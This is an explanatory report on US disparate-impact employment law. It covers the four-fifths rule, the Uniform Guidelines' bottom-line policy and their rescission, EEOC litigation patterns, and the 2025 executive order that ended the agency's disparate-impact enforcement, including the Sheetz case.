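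About 98.7 percent of Black employees' tests and 99.7 percent of white employees' tests were negative. If "selection" means passing, the impact ratio is 0.99. The trial judge applied the four-fifths rule and ruled for the department because the gap lacked practical significance, meaning it was too small to matter. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England, disagreed. The gap over the eight years was 7.14 standard deviations, and it was statistically significant on its own in at least three of those years. That was enough for a prima facie showing, the first step of a disparate-impact case, after which the employer must justify its practice.

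The 7.14 figure probably overstates the certainty. The department objected that many of the same people took the test year after year, so the results were not independent, as the calculation assumes they are. The court found that the department had raised this objection too late and supported it with only a vague footnote from an expert. The single-year results don't have this weakness, and they show a disparity in the same direction.

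Judge William Kayatta's opinion acknowledges several arguments for the practical significance requirement it rejects. He accepted that with enough data, any difference becomes statistically significant. If a coin lands on tails in 50.1 percent of a million flips, a statistician would reject the idea that it is fair, though the bias amounts to one flip in a thousand. Kayatta also accepted that the Guidelines could reasonably be read as interpreting Title VII to require practical significance. He added that very small gaps seldom hide an intent to discriminate, and that an employer who tries to remove one can't be confident that a new practice will do better.

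He still rejected the requirement, mainly because nobody could say what it meant. Statisticians have a conventional cutoff for ruling out chance, but none for deciding whether a gap is large enough to matter. A judge would have to rely on his own impression, and neither side could predict it. Importance also depends on the kind of harm. A small rise in a drug's mild side effects may be tolerable when the same rise in deaths would not be. Similarly, losing a few points on one part of a promotion exam is a lesser harm than losing a police career after being identified as a drug user.

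The four-fifths rule could not fill the gap, as the opinion shows with a hypothetical police force of 500 Black and 1,200 white officers. If a policy led the force to fire 90 Black officers and no white officers, 82 percent of the Black officers and 100 percent of the white officers would keep their jobs. The ratio would be 0.82, above the 0.8 threshold, so there would be no adverse impact under the rule. But if the force gave raises to 12 white officers and 3 Black officers, or 1 percent and 0.6 percent, there would be. If the rule compared firing rates instead of retention rates, firing a single Black officer and no white officers would be enough to show adverse impact.

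The court thought that other parts of the law already protected employers against trivial claims. Small gaps are hard to prove without large samples, which plaintiffs often lack. An employer with a good reason for its practice can keep it unless the plaintiff shows that an alternative would reduce the gap. A plaintiff who used a large sample to prove a tiny gap must show this with equal statistical confidence, which gets harder as the gap shrinks. If the employer has no good reason for the practice, the court saw little point in keeping it just because it harmed few people.

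This last argument is the strongest part of the opinion, but it understates the cost of a lawsuit to an employer that is going to win. The retailer in the example would have a statistically significant gap whenever its rates differed by more than about 1.4 percentage points, and few employers that size could keep every test within that margin for every group. Employers that size would have to be ready to defend their tests with experts. Stenger (2015), in *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston*, argued that courts should require practical significance after all.

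Some courts had already done something like that. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, found no disparate impact in a statistically significant gap because the gap was limited in size. Maatman and Riley (2014), lawyers who represent employers, wrote that the Boston ruling might have split the appeals courts. The Supreme Court has never resolved the question. In *Watson* it called the four-fifths rule no more than a rule of thumb for courts, and in *Ricci* it described the first step as a threshold showing of a significant statistical disparity "and nothing more". But the pass rates there were 37.5 percent for Black and Hispanic candidates and 64 percent for white candidates, so the Court did not need to consider a small gap.

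The four-fifths rule cannot defeat a strong claim or save a weak one. In 1985 the First Circuit had refused to let a plaintiff rely on it when the sample was too small to rule out chance. In both decisions the court treated the ratio as a rough guide that gives way to a proper statistical test.

The officers had established disparate impact, but that was only the first step of the legal test. When the case returned to the First Circuit, the judges considered the defence and the alternatives. According to Cano's *Case Alleging That Hair Follicle Drug Testing Has Disparate Impact on African-Americans*, they held in December 2016 that the officers could go to trial, because a reasonable factfinder could conclude that hair tests, followed by random urine tests for those who failed, would have been as accurate as hair tests alone.

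### The bottom line

The four-fifths rule concerns the size of a gap, while the "bottom line" policy in paragraph C of section 4 concerns where in the hiring process the agencies look for one. They start with the whole process, from application to job offer. If it has an adverse impact, they expect the employer to examine each part. If it doesn't, they will not, "in usual circumstances", expect the employer to examine or validate the parts, and will not act over the adverse impact of any one of them.

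If the parcel company kept its crate test but favoured women at interview, it could hire 25 percent of applicants of each sex. Under paragraph C, the agencies would then ordinarily leave the company alone, even though women's pass rate on the crate test is far below four-fifths of men's.

The agencies kept some exceptions. They may act over a single component if it helps to continue a pattern of job assignments created by earlier discrimination, as Duke Power's diploma rule did for workers the company had kept in its Labor Department. They may also act if courts or agencies have generally found the procedure unrelated to similar jobs. The Guidelines' examples are height and weight minimums and rules against hiring people with arrest records. In other unusual circumstances, the agencies may ask questions. Under paragraph E, they consider the employer's overall record on equal opportunity,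 including any affirmative action programme.

Paragraph C is more explicitly a statement of enforcement policy than paragraph D. The agencies adopted it "in the exercise of their administrative and prosecutorial discretion". When they published the Guidelines, they added that the document did not address the underlying question of law, and that a person who lost a job because of one component of a selection process could still go to the agencies and to federal court.

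### Connecticut v. Teal

The Supreme Court took up that question of law four years later. Connecticut had provisionally promoted Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of its Department of Income Maintenance to supervise decisions about welfare eligibility. After almost two years in the job, they had to pass a written test to keep it. The state gave the test to 329 candidates in December 1978.

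The average score was 70.4 out of 100, and Black candidates scored 6.7 points below white candidates on average. The state set the pass mark at 65, apparently to reduce the effect of that gap. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 passed, or 54 percent, which was about 68 percent of the rate for the 259 white candidates. The state didn't dispute that this was well below four-fifths. The gap in pass rates was also roughly 3.8 standard deviations, so the test would have failed either measure. Teal and the other three women, who were among those who failed, sued in April 1979.

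More than a year later, about a month before the trial, the state made promotions from the list of people who had passed. It considered past performance, supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority, and then applied what the appeals court called an affirmative action programme, a label the state contested. It promoted 11 Black candidates and 35 white ones, or 22.9 percent of the Black candidates who had taken the test and 13.5 percent of the white ones. The promotion rate for Black candidates was about 1.7 times the rate for white candidates. The state argued that this result was a complete defence.

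The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the defence by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan relied on the wording of Title VII, which forbids practices that tend to deprive "any individual" of opportunities. The law protected each woman's chance to compete on job-related criteria, and the state could not make up for denying her that chance by promoting someone else of her race. The state also asked the Court to defer to the Guidelines, but Brennan answered that they were neutral at most, because paragraph C described only when the agencies would take action.

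Disparate treatment concerns what an employer did to a person, but a disparate-impact plaintiff proves her case with figures about a group. Teal did not have to show that she would have passed a better test. Justice Lewis Powell argued in dissent that if she could use group figures from the middle of the process, the state should be able to answer with group figures from the end. He had a point about the logic of the proof, but Brennan's reading of the statute was stronger because the statute speaks of individuals. Congress left the decision standing when it rewrote the law in 1991.

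The Justice Department filed a brief supporting Connecticut, but the EEOC declined to join it. After Connecticut lost, the agencies did not need to change paragraph C, because it had never been a statement about liability, and its wording is the same today. The agencies will therefore ordinarily leave alone an employer whose final numbers are balanced, but the people its test rejected can still sue and win.

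### Should an agency have a threshold?

The simplest reason for a threshold is a shortage of staff. The EEOC files only about a hundred merits suits a year, far fewer than the number of employers whose tests produce some gap between groups, so it has to decide which gaps to ignore. With a published rule, employers can see that decision in advance, and officials are less tempted to choose targets by other means. The four-fifths ratio is also easy to use, since a personnel clerk in 1978 could calculate it by hand. The First Circuit criticized the rule but accepted that it could help agencies use their discretion and help employers who did not want a full statistical study.

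A threshold also keeps an agency from pursuing trivial gaps. Tiny gaps are statistically significant only when there are many applicants, so an agency that sued over every significant difference would spend much of its time on large employers whose tests pass men and women at almost the same rate. A minimum gap is much easier to defend as a way for an agency to choose its cases than as a limit on the rights of a person the test excluded.

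This threshold is a poor way to ration enforcement. It doesn't account for how many people a practice affects, so it can draw attention to the restaurant and away from the retailer. It is also nearly useless for steps that most people pass, such as a drug test or a background check, even when failing ends someone's career. An agency short of staff would presumably prefer to start with the practices that exclude the most people with the least justification, and neither the ratio nor the bottom line identifies those. Requiring both statistical significance and a minimum number of people affected would work better, though choosing the minimum would still take judgement.

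The bottom line policy gives an employer a reason to keep a bad test and adjust its overall numbers afterwards, which doesn't help the people who failed the test. It may also tempt the employer to adjust those numbers by preferring people of one race or sex. Critics see this temptation as the Guidelines' worst fault and the basis for a constitutional objection.

People also mistake the enforcement threshold for the law. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces this error through research on responsible AI, where computer scientists have treated one rule of thumb as the whole doctrine. The error also appears in audits of hiring software. A vendor whose product has a selection-rate ratio of 0.85 may tell its customers that it complies with disparate impact law. The ratio can't establish that, because a court would also consider how many people the software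 rejected, whether the gap could be due to chance, and whether the scores were related to the job.

### The rescission of the Guidelines

Agencies are now dismantling the Guidelines one at a time. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion that they were unlawful. OPM (2026) cites that opinion as its reason for removing references to the Guidelines from federal personnel regulations. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026), the change took effect on July 31 as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before considering public comments. Federal agencies must still use professionally developed, job-related selection procedures, and the law firm expects little practical effect on private employers for now.

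The EEOC's plan matters more to private employers. One of its two parts would rescind the interpretive text, including the four-fifths rule, the bottom line policy and the validation standards. The National Law Review (2026) reported that the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The agency sent the rescission to the White House for review in October but had published no final rule by early December 2026. Section 4 therefore has not been rescinded, although the Commission has stopped bringing nearly all the cases to which it would apply.

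The other part concerns the duty to keep records. Seyfarth, a law firm that represents employers, describes it as a separate rulemaking that is still at the proposal stage. The two parts need different procedures because only the record-keeping duty binds employers. As the EEOC (2026) acknowledges in its regulatory plan, Title VII lets it make binding rules only on procedure, records and reporting. The four-fifths rule is an interpretation, which an agency can generally withdraw without asking for public comment. To repeal the record-keeping duty, the EEOC has to propose the change and take comments first.

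On June 24, 2026, about two weeks after the Justice Department's opinion, the White House office that reviews federal paperwork renewed the record-keeping requirement without change until June 30, 2029. DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers, advises federal contractors to treat the requirement to collect applicants' race and sex as fully in effect.

The remaining copies belong to the Labor and Justice Departments. A notice from the EEOC (2025), published that January, listed four places where the Guidelines appear in federal regulations, one for each agency that adopted them. According to the EEOC's agenda entry, its own rescission would not affect how the other agencies interpret and apply them. The Labor Department's copy, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), was still in force in mid-June 2026. It applies to federal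 contractors and has lost much of its legal basis, because it rests partly on Executive Order 11246, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Nothing suggests that the Labor Department means to enforce it. The Justice Department is unlikely to apply a text that its own lawyers have declared unconstitutional, whatever its regulations contain.

### What changes without a threshold

Repeal would make little immediate difference to the EEOC's caseload, because the Commission's present policy already excludes more cases than any ratio would. It would matter if a later Commission wanted to bring disparate impact cases again. That Commission would have no published threshold for which gaps to pursue. It could pursue any statistically significant gap, leave the matter to its lawyers, or vote for a new threshold, and employers would have to guess which.

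Courts would keep their own test if the Guidelines were rescinded. Judges took the threshold of two or three standard deviations from *Castaneda*, and the duty to justify a practice comes from the statute, so a plaintiff's first step would stay the same. Employers may be worse off in one respect. When the Boston police argued that a gap could be too small to count, the Guidelines were their best authority, and the First Circuit found no other statute, regulation or case that offered a numerical measure of practical significance. A company making the same argument after a rescission would have even less to cite.

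An employer would also lose whatever protection the Guidelines gave it under the statutory defence for good-faith reliance on a written EEOC interpretation. That protection was probably weak. The employer would have had to show that it relied on the four-fifths rule or the bottom line as a reading of Title VII, when the agencies had written that the rule was not a legal definition and that the bottom line did not address the legal question. But it could at least show a judge that it had followed the government's published advice.

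Losing the applicant records that section 4 requires would hurt plaintiffs more than losing its four-fifths ratio. The *Wards Cove* majority relied on those records when it required plaintiffs to prove the impact of each practice they challenged. The EEOC's regulatory plan gives priority to ending another source of data, the workforce reports by race and sex that larger employers file each year. If the applicant records went too, a rejected applicant could still demand an employer's files in a lawsuit, but the employer might never have counted who failed its test. Without section 4, the agencies would also lose their power to infer adverse impact from missing records.

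## Why did the EEOC bring few disparate-impact cases even before 2025?

The EEOC receives far more complaints than it takes to court. Workers filed 91,503 charges in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to HRMorning's *New EEOC Report*, and the agency filed 94 merits suits, or one for about every 970 charges. It filed about 97 suits in fiscal 2026.

The table compares these figures with those from earlier years and gives the number of lawyers in the EEOC's field offices, who bring its suits. The suit and staff figures come from the EEOC's *Office of General Counsel Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report*, and the earlier charge figures come from Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

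| Fiscal year | Charges | Merits suits | Charges per suit | Field lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 61,331 | 116 | 529 | 175 |
| 2022 | 73,485 | 91 | 808 | 181 |
| 2023 | 81,055 | 143 | 567 | 210 |
| 2024 | 88,531 | 111 | 798 | 186 |
| 2025 | 91,503 | 94 | 973 | 159 |

Many suits arise from charges filed in earlier years, so the ratios are rough. The agency used to sue more often, filing as many as 300 merits suits a year in its busiest years, according to Seyfarth Shaw.

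The EEOC publishes no count of disparate-impact charges or suits. Its *Enforcement and Litigation Statistics* breaks down charges by protected trait, statute, state and outcome, but not by legal theory. The general counsel's report sorts suits by trait and by issue, so a suit over a prejudiced manager and a suit over a badly designed test can both appear under "hiring".

The issues raised in the EEOC's suits still give a rough idea of how many involved disparate impact. Of the 94 suits in fiscal 2025, 64 concerned dismissal, 40 a refusal to accommodate a worker, 29 harassment and only 16 hiring, with some raising more than one issue. Four challenged a qualification standard, all on behalf of disabled people, and one sex discrimination suit challenged a test. Disparate-impact claims mostly attack hiring and promotion requirements, so the EEOC probably brought only a handful that year.

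That year included eight months under President Trump, but the EEOC's older cases show a similar pattern. The report describes ten settlements of systemic suits, the agency's term for cases about discrimination with a broad effect on a company, industry or region. The EEOC had filed all ten before 2025, and nine alleged deliberate discrimination, such as car dealerships refusing to hire women to sell cars. The exception was a disability suit against a trucking group, Western Distributing, which required workers to have no medical restrictions before returning to work. The EEOC filed it in 2016 and settled it for $919,000 in 2025, after a split jury verdict.

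### Finding a case without a complaint

Most EEOC investigations begin with a complaint, and disparate impact is hard for an applicant to notice. A woman who fails the parcel company's crate test doesn't know that 70 percent of the women failed and 20 percent of the men, so she may think the test was fair and she was too weak. A worker whose boss fires her the week after she announces a pregnancy is much more likely to suspect discrimination.

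A commissioner's charge can fill this gap. Proposals for these charges come from EEOC field offices that notice a possible violation while investigating something else, from state or local agencies, and from the public. NT Lakis counted three commissioner's charges in each of fiscal 2020 and 2021, then 29 in 2022, 35 in 2023 and 33 in 2024. The 33 in fiscal 2024 made up fewer than one in 2,600 of all charges, and none of the lawsuits the EEOC filed that year grew out of a commissioner's charge.

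A field office can also widen an ordinary charge into a systemic investigation. If an applicant complains about one insulting interview, the investigator can ask for the records of everyone who applied. Courts have given the agency broad discretion to do this. In 2025 the Second Circuit enforced EEOC subpoenas against two clubs after a woman filed a charge alleging sexual harassment of dancers. The clubs had to hand over other workers' names, ages and races, although they estimated that this would take 300 hours and the woman had already sued on her own.

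Investigators also had a source of information that didn't depend on a complaint. From 1966, private employers with at least 100 workers, and federal contractors with at least 50, had to file an annual form, the EEO-1. It listed the number of workers by sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories (Greene 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The EEOC used the data to set priorities and in some investigations, according to Olson and Savage (2026), *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*. In fiscal 2024, the EEOC sued 18 employers for not filing the form, according to JD Supra's *Fiscal Year 2024 EEOC Litigation Focuses on Emerging Issues*.

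EEO-1 data covered employees but not applicants, which limited its use in disparate-impact cases. Suppose the parcel company reported 4 women among 200 loaders while similar warehouses nearby reported about 40. An investigator would have reason to look into the company but wouldn't know the cause, which might be the crate test, a manager who throws away women's applications, or a shortage of female applicants. Finding out would require the company's own hiring records.

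### The end of the EEO-1 reports

On December 8, 2026, the Commission voted 2-1 to end the reports. Andrea Lucas, its chair, argued that employers who expect scrutiny of their figures have a reason to manage them, including by hiring according to race or sex. In its July proposal, the Commission also called the data unnecessary for enforcement and too great a burden on employers and the agency. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat, voted against. According to WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026), she cited an EEOC suit against the waste company Allied Services, which the agency settled in April. The company allegedly rejected qualified women as truck drivers, and its EEO-1 reports showed one woman in a workforce of about 50 over four years.

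The same day brought news that the EEOC had carried out its plan to rescind the Uniform Guidelines.

Lucas says the agency can still subpoena workforce data when it investigates an employer. That answers part of the objection, since the EEO-1 was seldom enough to prove discrimination and a subpoena can get much better records. But a subpoena requires a charge, so somebody must suspect the employer first. Karla Gilbride, the EEOC's general counsel under President Biden, told NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) that EEO-1 data helped the agency quickly identify which employers to focus on.

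The agency also loses the data it uses to compare employers. The parcel company's 4 women among 200 loaders mean little unless an investigator knows what other warehouses report, and a subpoena to one company doesn't supply that. Some of the information will still exist elsewhere, since many large companies will probably keep collecting it and California and Illinois require similar reports. A later Commission could bring back the federal form, but it would need a new rule and would have no figures for the years in between.

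### Kaplan, Freeman and the cost of proof

Once the EEOC suspects that a practice has a disparate impact, it needs applicant-flow data, which record each applicant's race and sex and which steps they passed. Then it needs an expert to show that chance doesn't explain the gap in pass rates. Dial's strength test was a fairly easy case because Dial used one test and the sex of each person who took it was known. The agency had much more trouble with background checks.

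Kaplan Higher Education, which ran for-profit colleges, began checking job applicants' credit histories after it found that some employees had stolen students' money. The EEOC sued in December 2010, alleging that rejecting people over their credit histories had a disparate impact on Black applicants, the law firm Patterson Harkavy reported at the time. Kaplan had no record of applicants' race, so the EEOC obtained driving-licence photographs from state governments. Its expert, the industrial psychologist Kevin Murphy, had five people judge each applicant's race from the photographs and accepted a classification when at least four agreed.

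In April 2014, the Sixth Circuit upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude this evidence. Murphy had not shown that the method was reliable, and the EEOC itself discouraged employers from identifying race by sight. His sample was also unrepresentative. About 24 percent of the people in it had failed the credit check, compared with about 13 percent in the larger pool it came from. Judge Raymond Kethledge called his approach "a homemade methodology" and noted that the EEOC ran credit checks on applicants for 84 of its own 97 types of job.

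In February 2015, the EEOC lost a similar case against Freeman, which runs trade shows and conventions. It had sued in 2009, alleging that Freeman's credit checks disproportionately excluded Black applicants and that its criminal record checks disproportionately excluded Black applicants and men. Murphy was again the EEOC's expert. The Fourth Circuit upheld the exclusion of his reports because they contained so many mistakes. He had left out data from half of Freeman's branch offices while claiming to cover all its background checks, and he introduced new errors when he tried to correct the old ones. Judge Steven Agee, concurring, criticised the EEOC for continuing to rely on him.

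The EEOC lost both cases because, without an expert, it could not prove the first step of the test. Neither court decided that credit or criminal checks were lawful. The EEOC's choice of expert was a major reason for the losses, and a more careful statistician might have saved the Freeman case, where the data were better. But in Kaplan's case, no expert could have compared pass rates by race without first finding out the applicants' races.

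A court may also order the EEOC to pay a winning employer's legal fees if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable or groundless. In 2013 the Sixth Circuit upheld an award of about $750,000 to Peoplemark, a staffing firm, including roughly $526,000 for its experts. The EEOC had accused the firm of refusing to hire anyone with a felony record, and continued the case after documents showed that it had no such policy. In September 2015 the trial judge in the Freeman case ordered the EEOC to pay about $939,000.

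### Target, BMW and Dollar General

The EEOC did better when employers settled. In August 2015, Target agreed to pay $2.8 million over three assessments it had used to hire for professional jobs. The EEOC had found that the assessments disproportionately screened out applicants by race and sex and were not sufficiently job related. It also found that one of them was an unlawful medical examination under the disability statute. More than 3,000 rejected applicants were to share the money, an average of less than $1,000 each. The two sides reached the agreement in conciliation, so the EEOC did not have to sue.

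In 2008 BMW changed the contractor that handled logistics at its factory in South Carolina, and workers who wanted to stay had to pass a new criminal record check. The policy barred people with certain convictions, no matter how old the offence was. About 100 workers failed, 80 percent of them Black, and some had worked at the factory for years. The EEOC sued in 2013, and in September 2015 BMW agreed to pay $1.6 million and offer jobs to people its policy had excluded. Because these workers lost their jobs together, they could see who else had been excluded, which rejected applicants usually can't do.

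In June 2013, the EEOC sued Dollar General, a discount retailer, over the criminal record checks it ran after making conditional job offers. According to the complaint, about 10 percent of Black applicants failed the check, compared with 7 percent of other applicants. The case lasted until November 2019, when Dollar General agreed to pay $6 million. The company also had to hire a criminologist to design any criminal checks it used over the next three years.

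Dollar General's impact ratio, calculated from pass rates, was about 0.97, far above the four-fifths threshold. The EEOC sued anyway, presumably because hundreds of thousands of people had gone through the check and the gap was too consistent to be chance. The four-fifths rule and the bottom line policy must have prevented some EEOC cases, but they did not stop the agency from suing a large employer over a small gap.

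The EEOC may also have filed few lawsuits because it could get what it wanted without them, as Target's agreement suggests. In fiscal 2024 it obtained $469.6 million for private, state and local workers through mediation, conciliation and other settlements before any lawsuit, and $40.3 million through litigation, according to Resourceful Finance Pro's *EEOC Recovered Nearly $700M, Prevailed in 97% of Cases in FY 2024*. Former officials told Bloomberg Law that lawsuit counts leave out the charges the agency settles privately (*EEOC Bias Suits Drop in 2024 Despite Move to Democratic Majority*, 2024).

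Suits are therefore not a full measure of enforcement, but it is hard to tell how much disparate-impact enforcement happens without them. Conciliation produced only $52.5 million of the $528 million that the agency obtained before litigation in fiscal 2025. Most of the rest came from earlier settlements, often of one person's dispute with one employer. Because conciliation is confidential, nobody outside the agency can count the employers that dropped a test as a result.

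### What a successful case is worth

Since 1991, federal law (42 U.S.C. 1981a) has required proof of intent for compensatory damages, which cover harm such as distress, and punitive damages, which punish the employer. The combined cap rises with the employer's size, from $50,000 per person for a company with 15 to 100 employees to $300,000 for one with more than 500.

Suppose the woman who failed the crate test found another job at the same wage after two months. Her back pay would be two months' wages, perhaps $6,000, because a court deducts what she earned elsewhere. If the parcel company had 600 employees and she could prove that it rejected her because she was a woman, she could ask for up to $300,000 more. Each person may recover even less than back pay like hers in a disparate-impact hiring case, because courts often estimate how many jobs the excluded group would have gotten and divide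 the lost pay among everyone the test rejected.

The rule affects the EEOC less directly than it affects private lawyers, who often work for a share of what the client wins. The law professors Schlanger and Kim, in *The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and Structural Reform of the American Workplace*, point out that public funding lets the agency take cases in which damages are low or hard to prove. Unlike private lawyers bringing a class action, the agency also doesn't need a judge's permission to sue on behalf of a group.

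But damages also give the EEOC bargaining power. Schlanger and Kim describe another case against Dial, over the sexual harassment of women at its soap factory in Illinois. The trial judge ruled that the jury that decided liability could then award punitive damages. The EEOC's lead lawyer, John Hendrickson, said this gave the agency "powerful leverage". Dial settled for $10 million in 2003, days before the trial, and about 100 women shared the money. An employer that faces only a disparate-impact claim does not risk a jury trial or punitive damages, so it has less reason to settle.

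The damages rule also gives EEOC lawyers a reason to look for evidence of intent behind a statistical gap. In an age case against a Florida branch of Enterprise, the car rental company, people aged 40 or over made up about 15 percent of applicants for management trainee jobs but fewer than 3 percent of those hired. The EEOC found more than 125 witnesses who could testify to questions about their age, discouragement from applying or similar treatment, and it sued for a pattern of intentional discrimination rather than challenging a neutral practice that caused the gap. Enterprise paid $1.8 million. The age statute has its own rules on damages, but Title VII encourages the same choice.

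### Lawyers, money and votes

Low staffing explains the total number of suits fairly well. In each year from 2021 to 2025, the EEOC filed between five and seven merits suits for every ten field lawyers. The agency filled 450 posts in fiscal 2021, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2022). In 2023 it had 210 field lawyers, the most in those five years, and filed the most suits. Another law firm, Duane Morris (2024), counted 25 systemic suits that year, almost double the number in each of the previous three years. Over the next two years, the number of lawyers fell by a quarter and the number of suits by a third.

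The EEOC also has little money for litigation. The general counsel's report describes an increase in litigation support funding for fiscal 2025, but its table shows a fall from $3.48 million to $2.01 million. With 180 merits cases open at the end of the year, that was about $11,000 a case. The EEOC has in-house experts who can testify, but if it had to hire outside experts at the price Peoplemark paid, one case would use about a quarter of the year's litigation support funding.

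Yet an agency that can bring only a hundred suits has good reason to choose those that help the most people. The Target agreement alone covered more people than all 120 merits suits that the EEOC resolved in fiscal 2025, which brought relief to an estimated 2,505 people. A staff shortage therefore can't by itself explain why so few of the hundred suits concerned tests. The risk and expense of proving such cases, and the small sums each person receives, must also be part of the explanation.

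Needing the commissioners' approval may have discouraged EEOC lawyers from proposing some suits, but the agency doesn't publish the cases they decided not to propose. From 1996 to 2021 the Commission let its general counsel decide on most lawsuits but kept some decisions for itself. Its 2012 enforcement plan reserved cases that needed major spending, such as on expert witnesses, which disparate-impact suits often require. Early in fiscal 2021 the Commission began reviewing every proposed suit for five days to decide which needed a vote. Commissioners voted on only 10 of the 94 suits in fiscal 2025, but since January 2026 nearly all merits suits have needed a vote.

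Changes in the Commission's majority explain even less about its filings before 2025. The EEOC filed 199 merits suits in fiscal 2018, under President Trump, the most in the past decade. In the three full fiscal years under President Biden, the total ranged from 91 to 143, and it dropped in 2024 even though Democrats held the majority. HR Dive (2025) reports that lawyers at Seyfarth blamed a lack of resources for that slow year. Politics had more influence on the kinds of cases the EEOC brought. Systemic filings fell from 25 in fiscal 2023 to 6 in fiscal 2025. The Commission approved all 6 before it lost its quorum in January 2025.

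### Ranking the explanations

The best-supported explanation for the small number of disparate-impact cases is that the EEOC depends on complaints, and the people who could complain can't see how pass rates differ between groups. Its suits are mostly about dismissal and harassment, which workers notice. EEOC commissioners can file charges without a complaint, but these have never been more than a tiny share of the agency's charges. Ranking the explanations is partly a judgement, because there is no count of disparate-impact cases.

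Difficulty of proof is the next explanation. The evidence for it is direct but comes from a small number of cases, including two appeals that the EEOC lost at the first step and two large bills for employers' legal fees. Staffing has the best statistical support, but the statistics explain the number of suits, not why so small a share of them concern tests.

The law clearly excludes damages in disparate-impact cases. This is probably important, but the evidence that it changed the EEOC's choices is mostly indirect. A preference for conciliation is a plausible explanation but almost impossible to check. Party control of the Commission is the weakest explanation for the years before 2025, because the number of suits stayed low even under Democratic majorities that wanted to use the doctrine.

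## How did the EEOC stop pursuing disparate impact, and may an agency do that?

Before 2025 the EEOC brought few disparate-impact cases, but its lawyers were free to propose one. That changed after April 23, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. In section 4 he told every federal agency to make disparate-impact rules a low priority for enforcement, whichever law they came from, and named the relevant section of Title VII as an example. In section 6 he gave the Attorney General and the EEOC's chair 45 days to review every pending investigation and lawsuit that relied on the theory and act on them in line with the order.

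A president can't repeal a statute by executive order, so Title VII still forbids unjustified disparate impact and workers can still sue over it. The order binds only the officials who would otherwise enforce that part of the law. Trump mainly argued that the doctrine pushes employers to hire by race, and so undermines civil rights law "by mandating, rather than proscribing, discrimination". The law firm Bricker Graydon, in *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over EEOC's Dismissal of Disparate Impact Claims*, objects that the order ignores employers' business necessity defence.

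### The case against Sheetz

The review soon ended a case already in court. In April 2024 the EEOC had sued Sheetz, a Pennsylvania-based convenience store chain, for rejecting applicants who failed a criminal record check. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Sheetz, Inc*, the agency had found that the check excluded 14.5 percent of Black, 13.5 percent of multiracial and 13 percent of Native American applicants, but less than 8 percent of white applicants. Those pass rates give an impact ratio of about 0.93 for Black applicants, so the check would have passed the four-fifths rule, but the agency sued anyway, as it had with Dollar General.

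In March 2025 Judge Stephanie Haines refused to dismiss the claims dating from 2015 and 2016, and the two sides were gathering evidence. On May 22 the EEOC wrote to potential class members that it would no longer seek money or a court order on their behalf. The Public Interest Law Center, which represents one of them, quotes the agency as saying the decision was "based solely on a Presidential directive". On June 6, the day before the 45 days ran out, the agency asked the judge to dismiss its claims.

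In that motion, the EEOC (2025) told the judge that its chair, Andrea Lucas, had found the case inconsistent with the executive order and had directed the agency's lawyers to end it. The agency did not argue that its evidence was weak. According to *Dismissal of Sheetz Case is a Shameful Abdication of EEOC's Mission*, a statement by the workers' rights advocacy group NELP, the Commission had voted to bring the suit. It could not vote on the withdrawal because it had no quorum in June 2025.

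The EEOC did try to protect the workers. It asked Judge Haines to wait at least 60 days so that they could find lawyers and intervene, which means joining the case as parties. Title VII gives this right to people on whose behalf the EEOC sues. Sheetz opposed the delay.

The day before, Kenni Miller had asked to take over the case on behalf of a class of rejected applicants. Miller, a Black man from Altoona, had worked as an overnight shift supervisor at a Sheetz store for just over a month when the company fired him over an old conviction. He also added a claim under a Pennsylvania law that restricts employers from rejecting people over convictions unrelated to the job. Sheetz argued that he did not belong to the class. According to the Altoona Mirror's *Sheetz asks judge to dismiss lawsuit* (2025), the EEOC's lawyer answered that Miller did belong to it and had an unconditional right to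 intervene.

On June 24, Judge Haines ruled that the EEOC could leave once she had decided Miller's request, and that the case might end with that decision. She had not decided the request by October 2025, according to the Clearinghouse. The workers' claims survived the EEOC's withdrawal only because of Miller's motion. If she grants it, he will still need her permission to represent a class.

A worker can find it easier to take over a suit that concerns only one person. *Transgender Worker Can Intervene In Bias Suit After EEOC Moves To Dismiss*, by Maatman, Palacios and Schaller, describes how the EEOC moved, under a different executive order, to drop its case against a company called Sis-Bro. In June 2025 a federal judge in Illinois let the worker join the case, while accepting that he could not dictate which cases the EEOC pursues.

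### The September 2025 memo

The EEOC dealt with the rest of its disparate-impact work in an internal memo dated September 15, 2025. It covered charges under Title VII and the age discrimination statute. National Law Review's *Final Impact?* (2025) quotes most of the instructions, and Drabic (2025) describes how staff were to treat charges that allege both kinds of discrimination:

- By September 30, staff had to close every pending charge that rested solely on disparate impact, send the worker a right-to-sue notice and record the reason as "other".
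- Staff did not have to close a charge in this way if they could reach a finding of no reasonable cause by October 31.
- In a charge that alleged both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, staff would investigate only the intentional discrimination.
- The agency would not start, develop or continue any lawsuit based on disparate impact.

Any exceptions needed approval from the agency's leaders, according to Paretti's *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination*. The exception for findings of no cause helped only employers. An investigator who had nearly finished a case could still conclude that the employer had complied with the law, but needed special approval to conclude that the employer had broken it.

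If the woman who failed the parcel company's crate test filed a charge today, the EEOC would send her a right-to-sue notice and do nothing more. If she also alleged that the manager wanted to keep women out, an investigator would examine his motives but not whether loaders need to lift 50 kilograms. The investigator might still ask for the test results, because a large gap that the company knew about can be evidence of intent, as in the Dial case. But if the manager had never looked at the results, the agency would have no case.

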